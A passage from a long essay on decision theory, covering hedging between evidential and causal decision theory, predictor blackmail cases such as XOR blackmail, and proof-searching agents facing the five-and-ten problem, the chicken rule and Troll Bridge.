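A critic might say the argument is rigged, because EDT counts correlations that CDT ignores and so will always have the higher stakes. MacAskill and colleagues answer with a counterexample. Sophie can win $10,000 for charity from the transparent box and perhaps $20,000 from the opaque one. Her evil twin, who always chooses as she does, faces the same problem with half the money and gives his winnings to a cause that does equal and opposite harm. With the twin included, EDT favours one-boxing by $4,800 instead of $9,600, while CDT still favours two-boxing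 by $10,000. MacAskill and colleagues admit such cases are rare, so in practice EDT will nearly always have the higher stakes for an altruist who accepts their view of the universe.

In an infinite universe the imbalance becomes extreme. Sophie would have infinitely many copies, and on one way of comparing infinite worlds, which adds up expected value over larger and larger regions around her, the stakes under EDT grow without limit while those under CDT stay fixed. She would then follow EDT if she had any credence in it above zero. That seems a good reason to distrust this way of hedging, since a theory she considers almost absurd could determine her choices in the same way. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that refusing to let tiny probabilities of enormous value decide has serious drawbacks of its own, such as making one's rankings depend on remote events that one's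 choice cannot affect. If that is right, the tendency of the highest stakes to dominate is a problem for expected value in general, including when it is used to hedge between decision theories.

### Doubt about how to weigh

Sophie could also doubt that she should weight theories by her credence in them. Perhaps she should just follow the theory she thinks is most likely to be correct. She seems to need a third level of theory to settle this, but she could have doubts about that level too, and so on without end.

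The weighted sum comes in two versions, because an agent's act might be evidence about which theory is correct. MacAskill imagines that Sophie has a 51% credence in EDT and faces a problem with equal stakes under both theories. She thinks that what typical people do in Newcomb problems is good evidence of which theory is right, and that she is typical. If she two-boxes, her credence in CDT will rise from 49% to 60%, and if she one-boxes, her credence in EDT will rise to 52%. These figures are consistent only if she is about 92% sure that she will one-box. The causal version uses her present credences and recommends one-boxing, while the evidential version evaluates each act using the credences she would have if she chose it, and recommends two-boxing. Following the evidential version foreseeably saves fewer lives here, which MacAskill takes as a reason to prefer the causal one.

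He replies to the regress in two ways. First, decision theory already takes account of uncertainty about the world, so if it is arbitrary to add uncertainty about decision theories and go no further, it is also arbitrary to consider only uncertainty about the world. Second, the higher-level theories usually recommend the same act, and then Sophie needn't choose between them. But in an appendix he constructs an exception, in which the recommended act alternates forever as she moves up the levels, and he accepts that there may then be no fact about which act is most rational. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume that it has a solution, but they don't offer one.

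### Predicting an agent who hedges

Once Sophie decides how to weigh the theories and works out the answer, she may be certain what she will do but still unsure which theory is correct. If she is certain she will one-box, two-boxing has probability zero, so its value under EDT is undefined, and so is her weighted sum for it. Her doubt about the theories keeps both acts possible only while she is also unsure how she will choose given that doubt.

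A predictor can't foresee what someone who hedges between decision theories will do from her favourite theory alone. If Sophie is 95% sure of CDT, a predictor who sorts people by their favourite theory will expect her to take both boxes and leave the opaque box empty. But at the usual stakes she takes only the opaque box, if she believes that the predictor's 99% record applies to her. If she knows how the predictor sorts people, she should realise that her choice is no evidence about what the opaque box contains, and so take both. For the original description of the problem to fit her, the predictor must account for her credences in the theories, her values, her beliefs about the predictor and her rule for combining them.

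At the usual stakes, Sophie may need only a rough estimate of her credence in EDT, enough to show that it is above 0.1%. Estimating it well enough is much harder near the point where she would switch. The online post *Newcomb's Problem as an Epistemic Rorschach Test* describes raising the sum in the transparent box from one cent to $100,000,000, and raises the question of what kind of thing the predictor must be when a player reaches her own threshold. With $98,000 in the box, Sophie one-boxes if her credence in EDT is 10.1% and two-boxes if it is 9.9%. If her credence drifts by that much from day to day, a predictor who examined her last week may do little better than chance, even with an excellent record on players whose minds were made up. That record would then overstate how much evidence her act gives about the opaque box. If the predictor's accuracy is 75%, the sum at which she should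 switch falls from about $98,000 to about $50,000.

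## Blackmail by a predictor

In the predictor blackmail case, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls XOR Blackmail, an honest predictor finds out whether Eve's house has termites and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a letter demanding it. The predictor sends the letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house already has termites, which would cost Eve $1,000,000 whether or not she pays, or she will pay on receiving the letter. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true.) The predictor explains all this in the letter.

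*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) introduced the case with larger sums. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent from its source code asks it for $100 million on the same terms. An agent that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

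### Before and after the letter

Suppose there is a 1% chance of termites and the predictor is never wrong. Who gets a letter depends on what they would do with it:

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Payers have termites exactly as often as refusers do, and they also lose $1,000 in the other 99% of cases.

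Receiving the letter changes Eve's calculation under EDT. Paying now implies that she has no termites, so it is worth −$1,000, while refusing implies that she has them, so it is worth −$1,000,000. She therefore pays, and a predictor who knows this can collect $1,000 from her whenever her house has no termites.

Under CDT, her act has no effect on the termites, so paying is worth $1,000 less than refusing, whatever she thinks the chance of termites is. Under FDT, changing the output of her decision function would change whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites. Paying is therefore worth −$10,990 and refusing −$10,000, as in the table. (The sum in *Cheating Death in Damascus* would give −$11,000 for paying, because it also subtracts the $1,000 when there are termites, although a payer with termites never gets the letter.)

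Carl, who follows CDT, and Fiona, who follows FDT, both refuse to pay, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two agents disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Carl thinks he would still have received the letter and lost another $1,000, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. Fiona thinks she would have had the termites but no letter.

### What Eve knows about her disposition

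Yudkowsky and Soares say that Eve pays even if she has perfect self-knowledge, so the tickle defence can't help her. This is right if self-knowledge means knowing her beliefs and desires. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent with that knowledge may learn nothing more about the lesion from her act. But Eve knows that the letter is true, and its truth connects her act directly to the termites. However well she knows her beliefs and desires, refusing still means that she has termites, as long as she might either pay or refuse.

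But suppose she is also certain she will refuse, and then learns from the letter that she has termites. Paying has a probability of zero, so EDT gives it no value, and she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares don't count this as a success for EDT. They cite Joyce's complaint that we can't call a theory correct if it works only after somebody else has identified the best act and convinced the agent that she will choose it.

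Eve could also know her disposition without being quite certain of her act. Suppose the predictor reads dispositions perfectly but can't foresee the rare occasions when someone acts out of character. If Eve knows that she is disposed to refuse, the letter means she has termites, and paying would add $1,000 to her losses. If she knows that she is disposed to pay, the letter means she has no termites, and she would still have none if she refused. EDT therefore recommends refusing in both cases.

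This means that a known disposition to pay undermines itself. If Eve reliably follows EDT and knows that she is disposed to pay, she will refuse, so she was not disposed to pay after all. A known disposition to refuse has no such problem. An EDT agent who fully knows her disposition is therefore disposed to refuse, and the predictor gets nothing from her.

The values are as follows, with the last two rows using the predictor who reads dispositions:

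| What the agent knows | EDT: pay | EDT: refuse | CDT: pay | CDT: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her disposition (even chances before the letter) | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$11,000 | −$10,000 |
| That she will refuse | undefined | −$1,000,000 | −$1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| That she is disposed to refuse | −$1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| That she is disposed to pay | −$1,000 | $0 | −$1,000 | $0 |

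FDT's values are close to −$10,990 and −$10,000 in every row, because it evaluates both outputs without taking the letter as given.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible predictor and say that adapting the problem to a fallible one is a trivial exercise. The change makes little difference for an agent who knows nothing about her own disposition, but it can change whether an agent who knows her disposition should pay. If the predictor foresees even out-of-character acts, refusing always means termites, so an Eve who knows she is disposed to pay should pay. Van Fraassen's prisoners were in a similar position, because their slips gave them evidence beyond what their dispositions already provided.

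Eve must also know her disposition very exactly. Suppose she acts out of character 1% of the time and, before the letter, has a probability *d* of being disposed to pay. With a 1% chance of termites, the chance that she has them given the letter and a refusal is exactly 1 − *d*. If *d* is 99%, refusing is worth −$10,000 and paying about −$1,001, so she still pays. EDT recommends refusing only if *d* is at least 99.9% or below about one in ten million. The second limit is so strict because 99% of payers get the letter but only 1% of refusers do. If Eve thinks she is a refuser, getting the letter is evidence that she is wrong, and paying would be further evidence.

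### Choosing a policy before the letter

Updateless choice avoids the problem without any of this self-knowledge. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski defines updateless EDT as what results from asking an EDT agent to choose a policy as soon as it comes into existence. For Eve, the procedure is:

1. She goes back to the standpoint she held before the letter, when the chance of termites was 1%.
2. She lists her policies for what to do if a letter comes, which are to pay or to refuse.
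3. She works out the expected result of each policy, including the cases in which no letter comes. Paying is worth −$10,990 and refusing −$10,000.
4. She adopts the policy of refusing, and carries it out if the letter arrives.

If Eve skipped the first step and took the letter as given, a policy of paying would still mean no termites, so she would pay.

Demski had considered XOR blackmail the main effective argument for CDT over EDT, but concluded that it gives no reason to prefer CDT if agents should be updateless anyway. He intended his smoking robots example as a better argument, because reasoning from an earlier standpoint doesn't help the robots.

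Updateless EDT refuses to pay only because the policy itself is not evidence about termites. If careful homeowners were both more willing to pay and less likely to have termites, choosing to pay would be evidence against termites even before the letter arrived. A difference of about a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of termites would be enough to make updateless EDT pay. Eve would then need the tickle defence again.

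The way the predictor works might also push an agent towards the earlier standpoint. Treutlein (2017) argues in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that if the predictor simulates Eve reading the letter, she can't know whether she is the real Eve or the simulation, and that this makes her reasoning "more updateless". Whether it makes her refuse to pay depends on how she assigns probabilities. The simulated Eve reads a letter whether or not there are termites, so Eve might treat the letter as no evidence about them. The chance of termites then stays at 1%, and she refuses, assuming she cares only about the real Eve's money. If she instead weights each possibility by how many Eves read a letter in it, the chance of termites is about 0.5% if she pays and 2% if she refuses, so she pays.

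### The case for paying

A defender of EDT can accept all these sums and still say that Eve should pay. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), though critics of EDT, state its rationale clearly in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. To estimate how well she would do by performing an act, an agent should consider only the worlds in which she performs it. Eve has the letter, and in every world where she has it and pays, her house is sound. In every world where she has it and refuses, her house is infested. The average losses of payers and refusers include those of many people who never got a letter, but Eve has received one.

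This reverses the usual positions in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers point out that they end up richer and two-boxers reply that the comparison should be among people facing boxes with the same contents. In the blackmail case, the defender of EDT compares only people who hold letters, among whom payers do far better. The critic compares people whose houses are in the same condition, among whom payers never do better and sometimes lose $1,000.

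In a comment on the online post *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem*, a reader offers a different defence of EDT, arguing that losing money to blackmail need not count against the theory because blackmail is a kind of attack, and somebody could attack the followers of any theory. But the predictor in this case sends letters according to what people will do, not which theory they follow, so anyone who would refuse is safe from her.

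EDT's own earlier advice is a bigger problem for the defender. Before any letter arrives, an Eve who follows EDT would pay up to $990 to bind herself to refuse. She wouldn't learn anything surprising about predictors or termites from the letter, since she had already allowed for both possibilities. The defender has to say that each piece of advice was right given the evidence she had at the time. That position is consistent, but it means an agent can foresee that following good advice will lose her money.

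Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports the charge that EDT recommends managing the news, but they prefer a case without a predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes either red or green. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain he will make the same choice each time he sees red.

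If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does, the chance is about 87%, because he may already have rigged the light he is looking at. (The 87% figure is from a version in which the light's brightness also varies, which avoids a dispute about how to reason without knowing what time it is.) EDT therefore recommends paying, although payers and non-payers are tortured equally often.

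Isaacs and Levinstein say the tickle defence clearly fails here, because what matters is what John actually chooses. Their conclusion seems hasty. They allow that John might be slightly less than certain that he will choose the same way each time. Suppose he knows that he is disposed to pay, and that any lapse would be confined to one round. Then keeping his dollar now is almost no evidence of whether he rigged the light earlier. As with Eve, knowing the disposition itself removes almost all the evidence the choice would otherwise provide, which knowing beliefs and desires may not do.

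### Threats sent only to payers

In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling Eve's case blackmail. In ordinary blackmail, refusing causes the harm, but this predictor didn't cause the termites, and a refuser who gets the letter has received a free and reliable warning about them.

Yudkowsky and Soares adapt a blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day, and she can't stop the program herself. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay.

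Once the program is running, both EDT and CDT recommend paying, since paying costs Eve $1,000 and refusing costs her $1,000,000. Her knowledge of her disposition makes no difference this time, because the harm depends on what she does. FDT recommends refusing, because an agent whose decision function output refusal would never have received the threat. Updateless EDT also recommends refusing, since a policy of refusing costs nothing and a policy of paying costs $1,000.

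If the blackmailer sometimes threatens refusers by mistake, their policy has a cost. When she makes this mistake with 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. Refusing is the better policy as long as the error rate is below 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares say that Fiona would pay at a rate of 0.011%, but that would make refusing cost only $110. They presumably mean 0.11%.)

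In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that the advice to refuse is insane. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who is certain never to face a similar choice again. That person might never have been blackmailed if he were the kind who refuses, but he has been, and he can no longer avoid the threat. Schwarz adds that whether FDT does better than CDT depends on how one measures success. Among people who have received a threat, those who pay do much better. FDT looks better only if one also counts the threats that its followers never receive.

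This resembles the defence of paying in XOR blackmail, but it is stronger here because Schwarz's victim can prevent his ruin by paying, whereas Eve's $1,000 buys her only good news. Schwarz also suggests another way to make an agent resist threats, by giving it enough pride to prefer ruin to submission. Such an agent would refuse to pay even if it followed CDT, and blackmailers who knew this would leave it alone.

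### Which policy the blackmailer predicted

Refusing to pay protects Eve only if the blackmailer's prediction depends on the policy she is now choosing. Soares and Fallenstein show how this can fail for CDT in a case they call retro blackmail. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original source code and predicts the agent's behavior by working out what that code would do, including whether it would modify itself to refuse to pay. The agent can still make this modification, but under CDT nothing it does now can affect what the original code would do.

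A CDT agent therefore expects no protection from the modification, only the risk of refusing a demand for $100 million and losing $150 million. If the agent is certain that the copy would not modify itself, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being modified. Letting the agent choose a policy when it first comes into existence doesn't help, because the researcher's prediction is still causally independent of that choice. Under FDT, the agent and the predicted copy run the same decision function, so if one accepts the modification, the other does too, and no threat arrives. An EDT agent that has not yet received a threat could reach the same conclusion by treating its own choice as evidence of the copy's.

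Even a small doubt about this connection can make paying the better policy. Suppose Eve thinks there is a probability *x* that the blackmailer is relying on something else, such as her record of giving in when she was younger, and will threaten her whatever her policy is now. If the blackmailer is otherwise perfect, refusing costs *x* × $1,000,000 on average, so it beats paying only if *x* is below 0.1%. If the blackmailer also threatens 0.09% of refusers by mistake, *x* must be below about 0.01%. An updateless agent should use the value of *x* from before the threat. A threat would be strong evidence that the blackmailer had relied on her record, but she already took that possibility into account when she chose her policy.

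Eve may also doubt that she would keep to her policy, but this is less serious. If the blackmailer can foresee exactly when Eve would give in, she sends a threat only on those occasions, and each one costs Eve $1,000. If the blackmailer can only estimate the chance that Eve will pay, she risks losing $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, so a threat is worth making only if that chance is above 99.9%. A chance of refusing of just over one in a thousand is then enough to protect Eve, provided the blackmailer knows about it, even if Eve doesn't.

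## Proving things about one's own program

A predictor who reads an agent's program can work out what the agent will do, and an agent with access to its own program can try to do the same. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if the program is deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output, and the agent also has a full description of its world, the agent will perform exactly one act. To compare that act with an alternative, the agent has to ask what would happen if its program gave an output it does not in fact give. They argue that nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of how to answer such questions.

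An ideal reasoner that knew its own program would also know the program's output. If it used EDT, it would be in the same position as the Eve who was certain of two-boxing, except that its certainty would follow from the code. CDT can still evaluate the acts that the program won't output, but it needs a causal graph in which the act is a single node, and an accurate description of a computer contains only transistors and other small parts.

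### Searching for proofs

An agent could instead try to prove what each act would lead to. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, treats the world as a program that runs the agent's program and outputs a payoff. The agent can read both programs, and it chooses as follows:

1. Up to some maximum length, search for proofs of statements of the form "if I do *a*, the payoff is *u*".
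2. Do the act with the highest payoff found.

The proofs use a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. In this system, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So if the agent does not do *a*, the statement "if I do *a*, the payoff is *u*" is true for every *u*. For example, when an agent leaves a bill on the table, "if I take the bill, I get $10" and "if I take the bill, I get nothing" are both true.

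Slepnev argues that these empty truths do no harm if the search is long enough. If the agent could prove that it won't do some act, it could also prove that the act has an enormous payoff. It would then do the act, and its system would have proved something false. This can't happen in a sound system, which proves only truths. But an agent that stops searching too early might find a misleading proof and miss the ones that would have outweighed it.

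### The five-and-ten problem

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show how badly this can go when an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The world program pays the agent the value of the bill it takes. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it proves such a statement with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

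Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent proves S, it takes the $5. The first half of S is then true because the world program pays the agent $5, and the second half is true because the agent does not take the $10, so the agent takes the smaller amount without believing anything false.

This shows that S would be true if the agent proved it, but not yet that a proof exists. The missing step is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In plain words, if a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem is:

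□(□P → P) → □P

Löb's theorem shows that a system of this kind can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. So if the system is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. If it could prove that there is no proof of 0 = 1, it could also prove "if there is a proof of 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and so, by the theorem, it could prove 0 = 1.

To apply the argument to S, take a sentence L that refers to itself and reads "if L is provable, then S". The system can reason as follows:

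1. Suppose L is provable. Then it is also provable that L is provable.
2. Together these imply S, so S is provable.
3. The agent would find the proof of S and take the $5, which would make S true.
4. So if L is provable, S is true. This is what L states, so the system has now proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and S follows.

The agent finds the proof of S and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. They stress that the agent can't correct the error by thinking longer, because the proof is valid. Doubts about its hardware often don't help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can go through the same argument assuming that it does.

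People don't seem to have this difficulty. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may believe something strange about taking the $5, such as that she would only do it if she had gone blind. This belief is harmless because she is taking the better bill anyway. The agent's strange belief is about the $10, and it keeps the agent from taking that bill.

Steps 1 and 2 rely on a few basic rules about provability, such as the rule that whatever is provable is provably provable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics that lead to Löb's theorem in this way and so are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves.

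### What the search must be like

Step 3 assumes that the agent will find a proof of S if there is one. A search with a length limit might miss it, but a version of Löb's theorem covers limited searches. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), this version holds if, whenever a proof exists, the system can confirm that it exists with a second proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the first. If the limit is high enough, the search will then find the self-fulfilling proof.

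A self-fulfilling proof can also be good for an agent to find. In that paper, a program called DupocBot plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if it finds a proof, within the limit, that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies meet, each will cooperate only if its own search succeeds. By Löb's theorem, both searches succeed once the limit is high enough, even though this looks circular. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) had already used the theorem to obtain cooperation between programs that can read each other's code, a situation it compares to Newcomb's problem.

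Demski and Garrabrant admit that they biased their example by having the agent take the $5 when it finds a suitable proof and the $10 by default. An agent could instead search for proofs of what each act pays, keep the first payoff it proves for each, and take the act with the higher payoff. If it tries short proofs first, it will take the $10, because the world program makes it very easy to prove that taking the $10 pays $10.

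This protection depends on the world being simple. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev 2012), the world program performs a long calculation before it pays out the larger sum. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.) This lengthens the natural proof but not necessarily the spurious one, which can ignore that part of the program. Slepnev also describes an agent that accepts any valid proof that some act is best, and a search procedure that gives this agent a spurious proof. So guaranteeing that the agent's proofs are valid isn't enough to protect it from spurious ones.

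Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, adds that an agent that keeps the first payoff it proves must know something about the order of its own search. To reason from "there is a proof that the $10 pays nothing" to "I will find that proof", it must know that no proof of another payoff would come first. If agents could always make this inference, the same argument would also prove that they take the $10, and the system would contradict itself.

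To study the effect of order, Benson-Tilsen gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can settle whether any given statement has a proof. For each act, the agent asks about the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one for which there is a proof. Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff it asks about first for each act. If ties go to the $10, the results in the five-and-ten problem are:

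| First payoff checked for the $5 | First payoff checked for the $10 | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|
| $5 or $10 | $0 | $5 |
| $0 | $0 | $10 |
| Any | $10 | $10 |

An agent might first look for a proof that taking the $5 pays $5 and taking the $10 pays $0. If it were provable that the agent leaves the $10, it would also be provable that taking the $10 pays $0. The agent would then assign the $10 that payoff and leave it. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that the agent leaves the $10.

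*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, an online post, objects that the usual argument confuses what a theory can prove with what a particular search will find. This is a fair complaint about loose versions of the argument. But Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the $5 if it finds S, whatever else it has proved, so it will still take the $5 if it searches for long enough.

### Doing what one has proved one won't do

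The standard repair comes from Vladimir Nesov. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds it into an agent that works like this:

1. If there is a proof of "I will not do *a*" for some act *a*, do *a* at once.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff *u* for each act such that there is a proof of "if I do *a*, the payoff is *u*". Give up if some act has no such proof.
3. Do the act with the highest payoff.

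Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe", and it is now known as the chicken rule. If Peano Arithmetic proved that the agent leaves the $10, the rule would make the agent take the $10, and Peano Arithmetic would have proved something false. So if Peano Arithmetic is sound, it has no such proof. It also has no proof that the agent takes the $5, since that would mean leaving the $10.

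The rule also excludes S. The agent can prove from the world program that taking the $10 pays $10. If it could also prove S, taking the $10 would have two different payoffs, which would imply that the agent doesn't take it. So the agent can prove only the correct payoffs, and it takes the $10.

This agent's program still determines what it does. Anyone who accepts that Peano Arithmetic is sound can follow the argument and conclude that the agent takes the $10. The agent has its complete program but can't deduce this before choosing, because its proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, which can't prove its own soundness.

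Benson-Tilsen finds this solution unattractive, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its program would keep the rule. But he proves that the simple agents he studies can guarantee the best act only if their search begins either with an impossibly high payoff for every act, which has the same effect as the chicken rule, or with the highest possible payoff, if there is one.

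Another drawback is that nobody could build the oracle. Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) describes an agent that doesn't need one. The agent searches until it has proved a payoff for every act, and notes the length, *L*, of the longest proof. For each act *a*, it then looks for proofs of "I will not do *a*" up to a much greater length, such as 10 to the power *L*, and does *a* if it finds one. If the proof of an act's payoff was spurious, this longer search would normally find the natural proof as well. Together the two proofs would show that the agent won't do the act, and the chicken rule would apply. The method can fail if the natural proof is exponentially longer than the spurious one.

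### Newcomb's problem with the agent's own code

Slepnev also writes Newcomb's problem as a program. The world program runs the agent's program once to make the prediction, and puts $1,000,000 in box B if the output is "one box". It then runs the agent's program again to determine which boxes the agent takes, and pays accordingly.

The repaired agent can see that both runs use the same program, so they must have the same output. From the world program alone, it can prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. Suppose it could also prove that one-boxing pays $42. The two conflicting payoffs would then let it prove that it doesn't one-box, and the chicken rule would make it one-box. A sound system can't prove a false statement, so the agent proves only the two correct payoffs and takes one box.

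Unlike a follower of CDT, this agent never considers the possibility of taking both boxes and finding the million, because no output of its program leads to that outcome. FDT also recommends one box, but it needs a graph with arrows for logical dependence. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a search for proofs needs no such graph. If the predictor's copy is written in a different programming language, the agent only has to prove that the copy always gives the same output as its own program.

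This also explains why the agent doesn't simply replace its own program with a constant, such as "take the $10", and run the world program to see what happens. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this method would give the right answers for his agents, whose payoffs depend only on what they do. But he is interested in agents that can recognise copies of themselves by reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that replaced its program only where it receives the boxes, and not where the predictor runs it, would treat the prediction as fixed and take both boxes. To avoid this, it would first have to find every copy of its program.

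### Predictors that search for proofs

A predictor might analyse the agent's program instead of running it. The online post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* shows that the outcome then depends on whether the agent or the predictor uses the stronger axioms. The post uses Peano Arithmetic and a stronger system, ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), which can prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound. The agent searches for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and does the first act for which it finds a proof.

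Suppose the predictor fills box B if she finds a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the agent will one-box. The agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length. The agent can prove that the predictor's conclusions are true, and that she will find a proof of whatever it does, because its search is finite. It can therefore prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, so it takes only box B, which is full.

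Now suppose they exchange systems, so that the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length and the agent can search all Peano Arithmetic proofs. The agent can follow the predictor's finite search to its end and find out what is in box B. If the box is full, the agent can prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and if it is empty, that two-boxing pays $1,000. It takes both boxes in either case. The predictor can prove this in ZFC, so she leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000.

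In this second case, the agent does worse because it can work out too much about the predictor. A comment on the post suggests that two-boxing might still be right, since the agent's system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent and so gives the agent no reason to trust the predictor. The case resembles the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, except that the agent learns what is in the box by calculating rather than looking. The agent would have to ignore the result of that calculation to get the million, just as an updateless agent ignores what it has seen.

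Soares and Fallenstein give another example in which an agent does worse because it is the better predictor. A person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the dollar amount they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The person has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and expects the agent to foresee this. The agent does, and writes 1.

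### Checking the best outcomes first

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of the proof-searching agent that has no separate chicken rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy that provably leads to the outcome it is checking. Adopting the policy satisfies the condition in the proof, so the outcome is guaranteed if the proof system is sound. No policy can provably lead to a better outcome, since the agent would have found that proof earlier.

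In retro blackmail, a researcher examines a copy of the agent's original code, and the best outcome for the agent is to receive no threat. The agent can prove that a policy of refusing to pay leads to this outcome, because the copy would refuse too. It refuses, since it has no such proof for a policy of paying.

This agent could sometimes know its own choice in advance without choosing badly. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, it immediately proves that taking the $10 pays $10, and takes it. Peano Arithmetic can verify these steps, so it can prove that the agent leaves the $5. Soares and Fallenstein's conclusion that Peano Arithmetic can't prove of any policy that the agent won't adopt it therefore seems too strong. But if the agent's own system proved that the agent leaves the $5, its proofs about taking the $5 would be useless, because every payoff follows from an act that the system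 has ruled out. *Third-person counterfactuals* traces a gap of this kind to the lack of an explicit chicken rule.

The gap matters when the same method has to evaluate somebody else's choice. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always outputs "Low" in a problem where High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. The program provably never chooses Med, so one can prove that if it chooses Med, it gets 3. The method may therefore select Med as the program's best option. They ask whether such a program counts as an agent or is more like a rock with "Low" written on it.

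Later work restates these agents in provability logic, a formal language with a symbol for "it is provable that". One version, modal UDT, has an optimality guarantee, which *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* extends. On any problem where the payoff provably depends only on the act, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory that provability logic can express. The guarantee requires that modal UDT's proof system be able to prove what the rival would do and what payoff the rival would get, so the right axioms can vary from problem to problem. The guarantee also doesn't cover problems in which the payoff depends on how the agent reached its decision.

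### Troll Bridge

Demski's online post *Troll Bridge*, which uses results by Sam Eisenstat, presents a problem of that excluded kind. An agent can cross a bridge or take a safe route. Crossing safely is worth 10, and the safe route is worth 0. If the agent crosses and its proof system, Peano Arithmetic, is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge, and the payoff is −10. The agent takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove, in a way that avoids the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem.

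Peano Arithmetic is presumably consistent, so the bridge is safe. The agent nevertheless proves that crossing is worth −10, as follows:

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing is worth −10, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent can prove that the safe route is worth 0, so it would cross only if it had also proved a better payoff for crossing.
3. It would then have proved two different payoffs for an act that it does perform, so its system would be inconsistent.
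4. The troll would therefore blow up the bridge, and crossing would be worth −10.

So if it is provable that crossing is worth −10, then crossing is worth −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable outright that crossing is worth −10, so the agent takes the safe route.

Demski objects that the agent is certain of an explosion when it should be unsure. He doesn't object to its choice not to cross, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its system is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. In a version with probabilities, the agent refuses to cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion.

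Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion. Inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, since it would both lead the agent to cross and cause the explosion. Crossing wouldn't make the system inconsistent, just as smoking doesn't cause the lesion, but the agent treats crossing as a sign of inconsistency and so doesn't cross. Demski thinks proof-searching agents behave like followers of EDT because both add the act to what they already know and see what follows. Unlike Eve, the agent in Troll Bridge can't solve the problem by learning more about itself, because it would need to know that its own reasoning is consistent.

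Demski calls the result a catch-22. Without the chicken rule or something similar, agents are open to spurious proofs, but every version of Troll Bridge he gives relies on such a rule. A commenter replies that the agent's reasoning seems sane, because it would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do.

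Demski answers with an example from chess. A player might reject a move because she would have to be insane to make it, without first looking at where it leads. The move may be good and seem insane only because she avoids it. This is convincing for chess, where the result of a move doesn't depend on why the player made it. But the troll does respond to the agent's reasons, so the commenter has a better case at the bridge. Demski accepts that his principle wouldn't lead the agent to the right decision there. It would only suggest that the agent shouldn't be certain of the explosion.

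## Uncertainty about what one's own program will output

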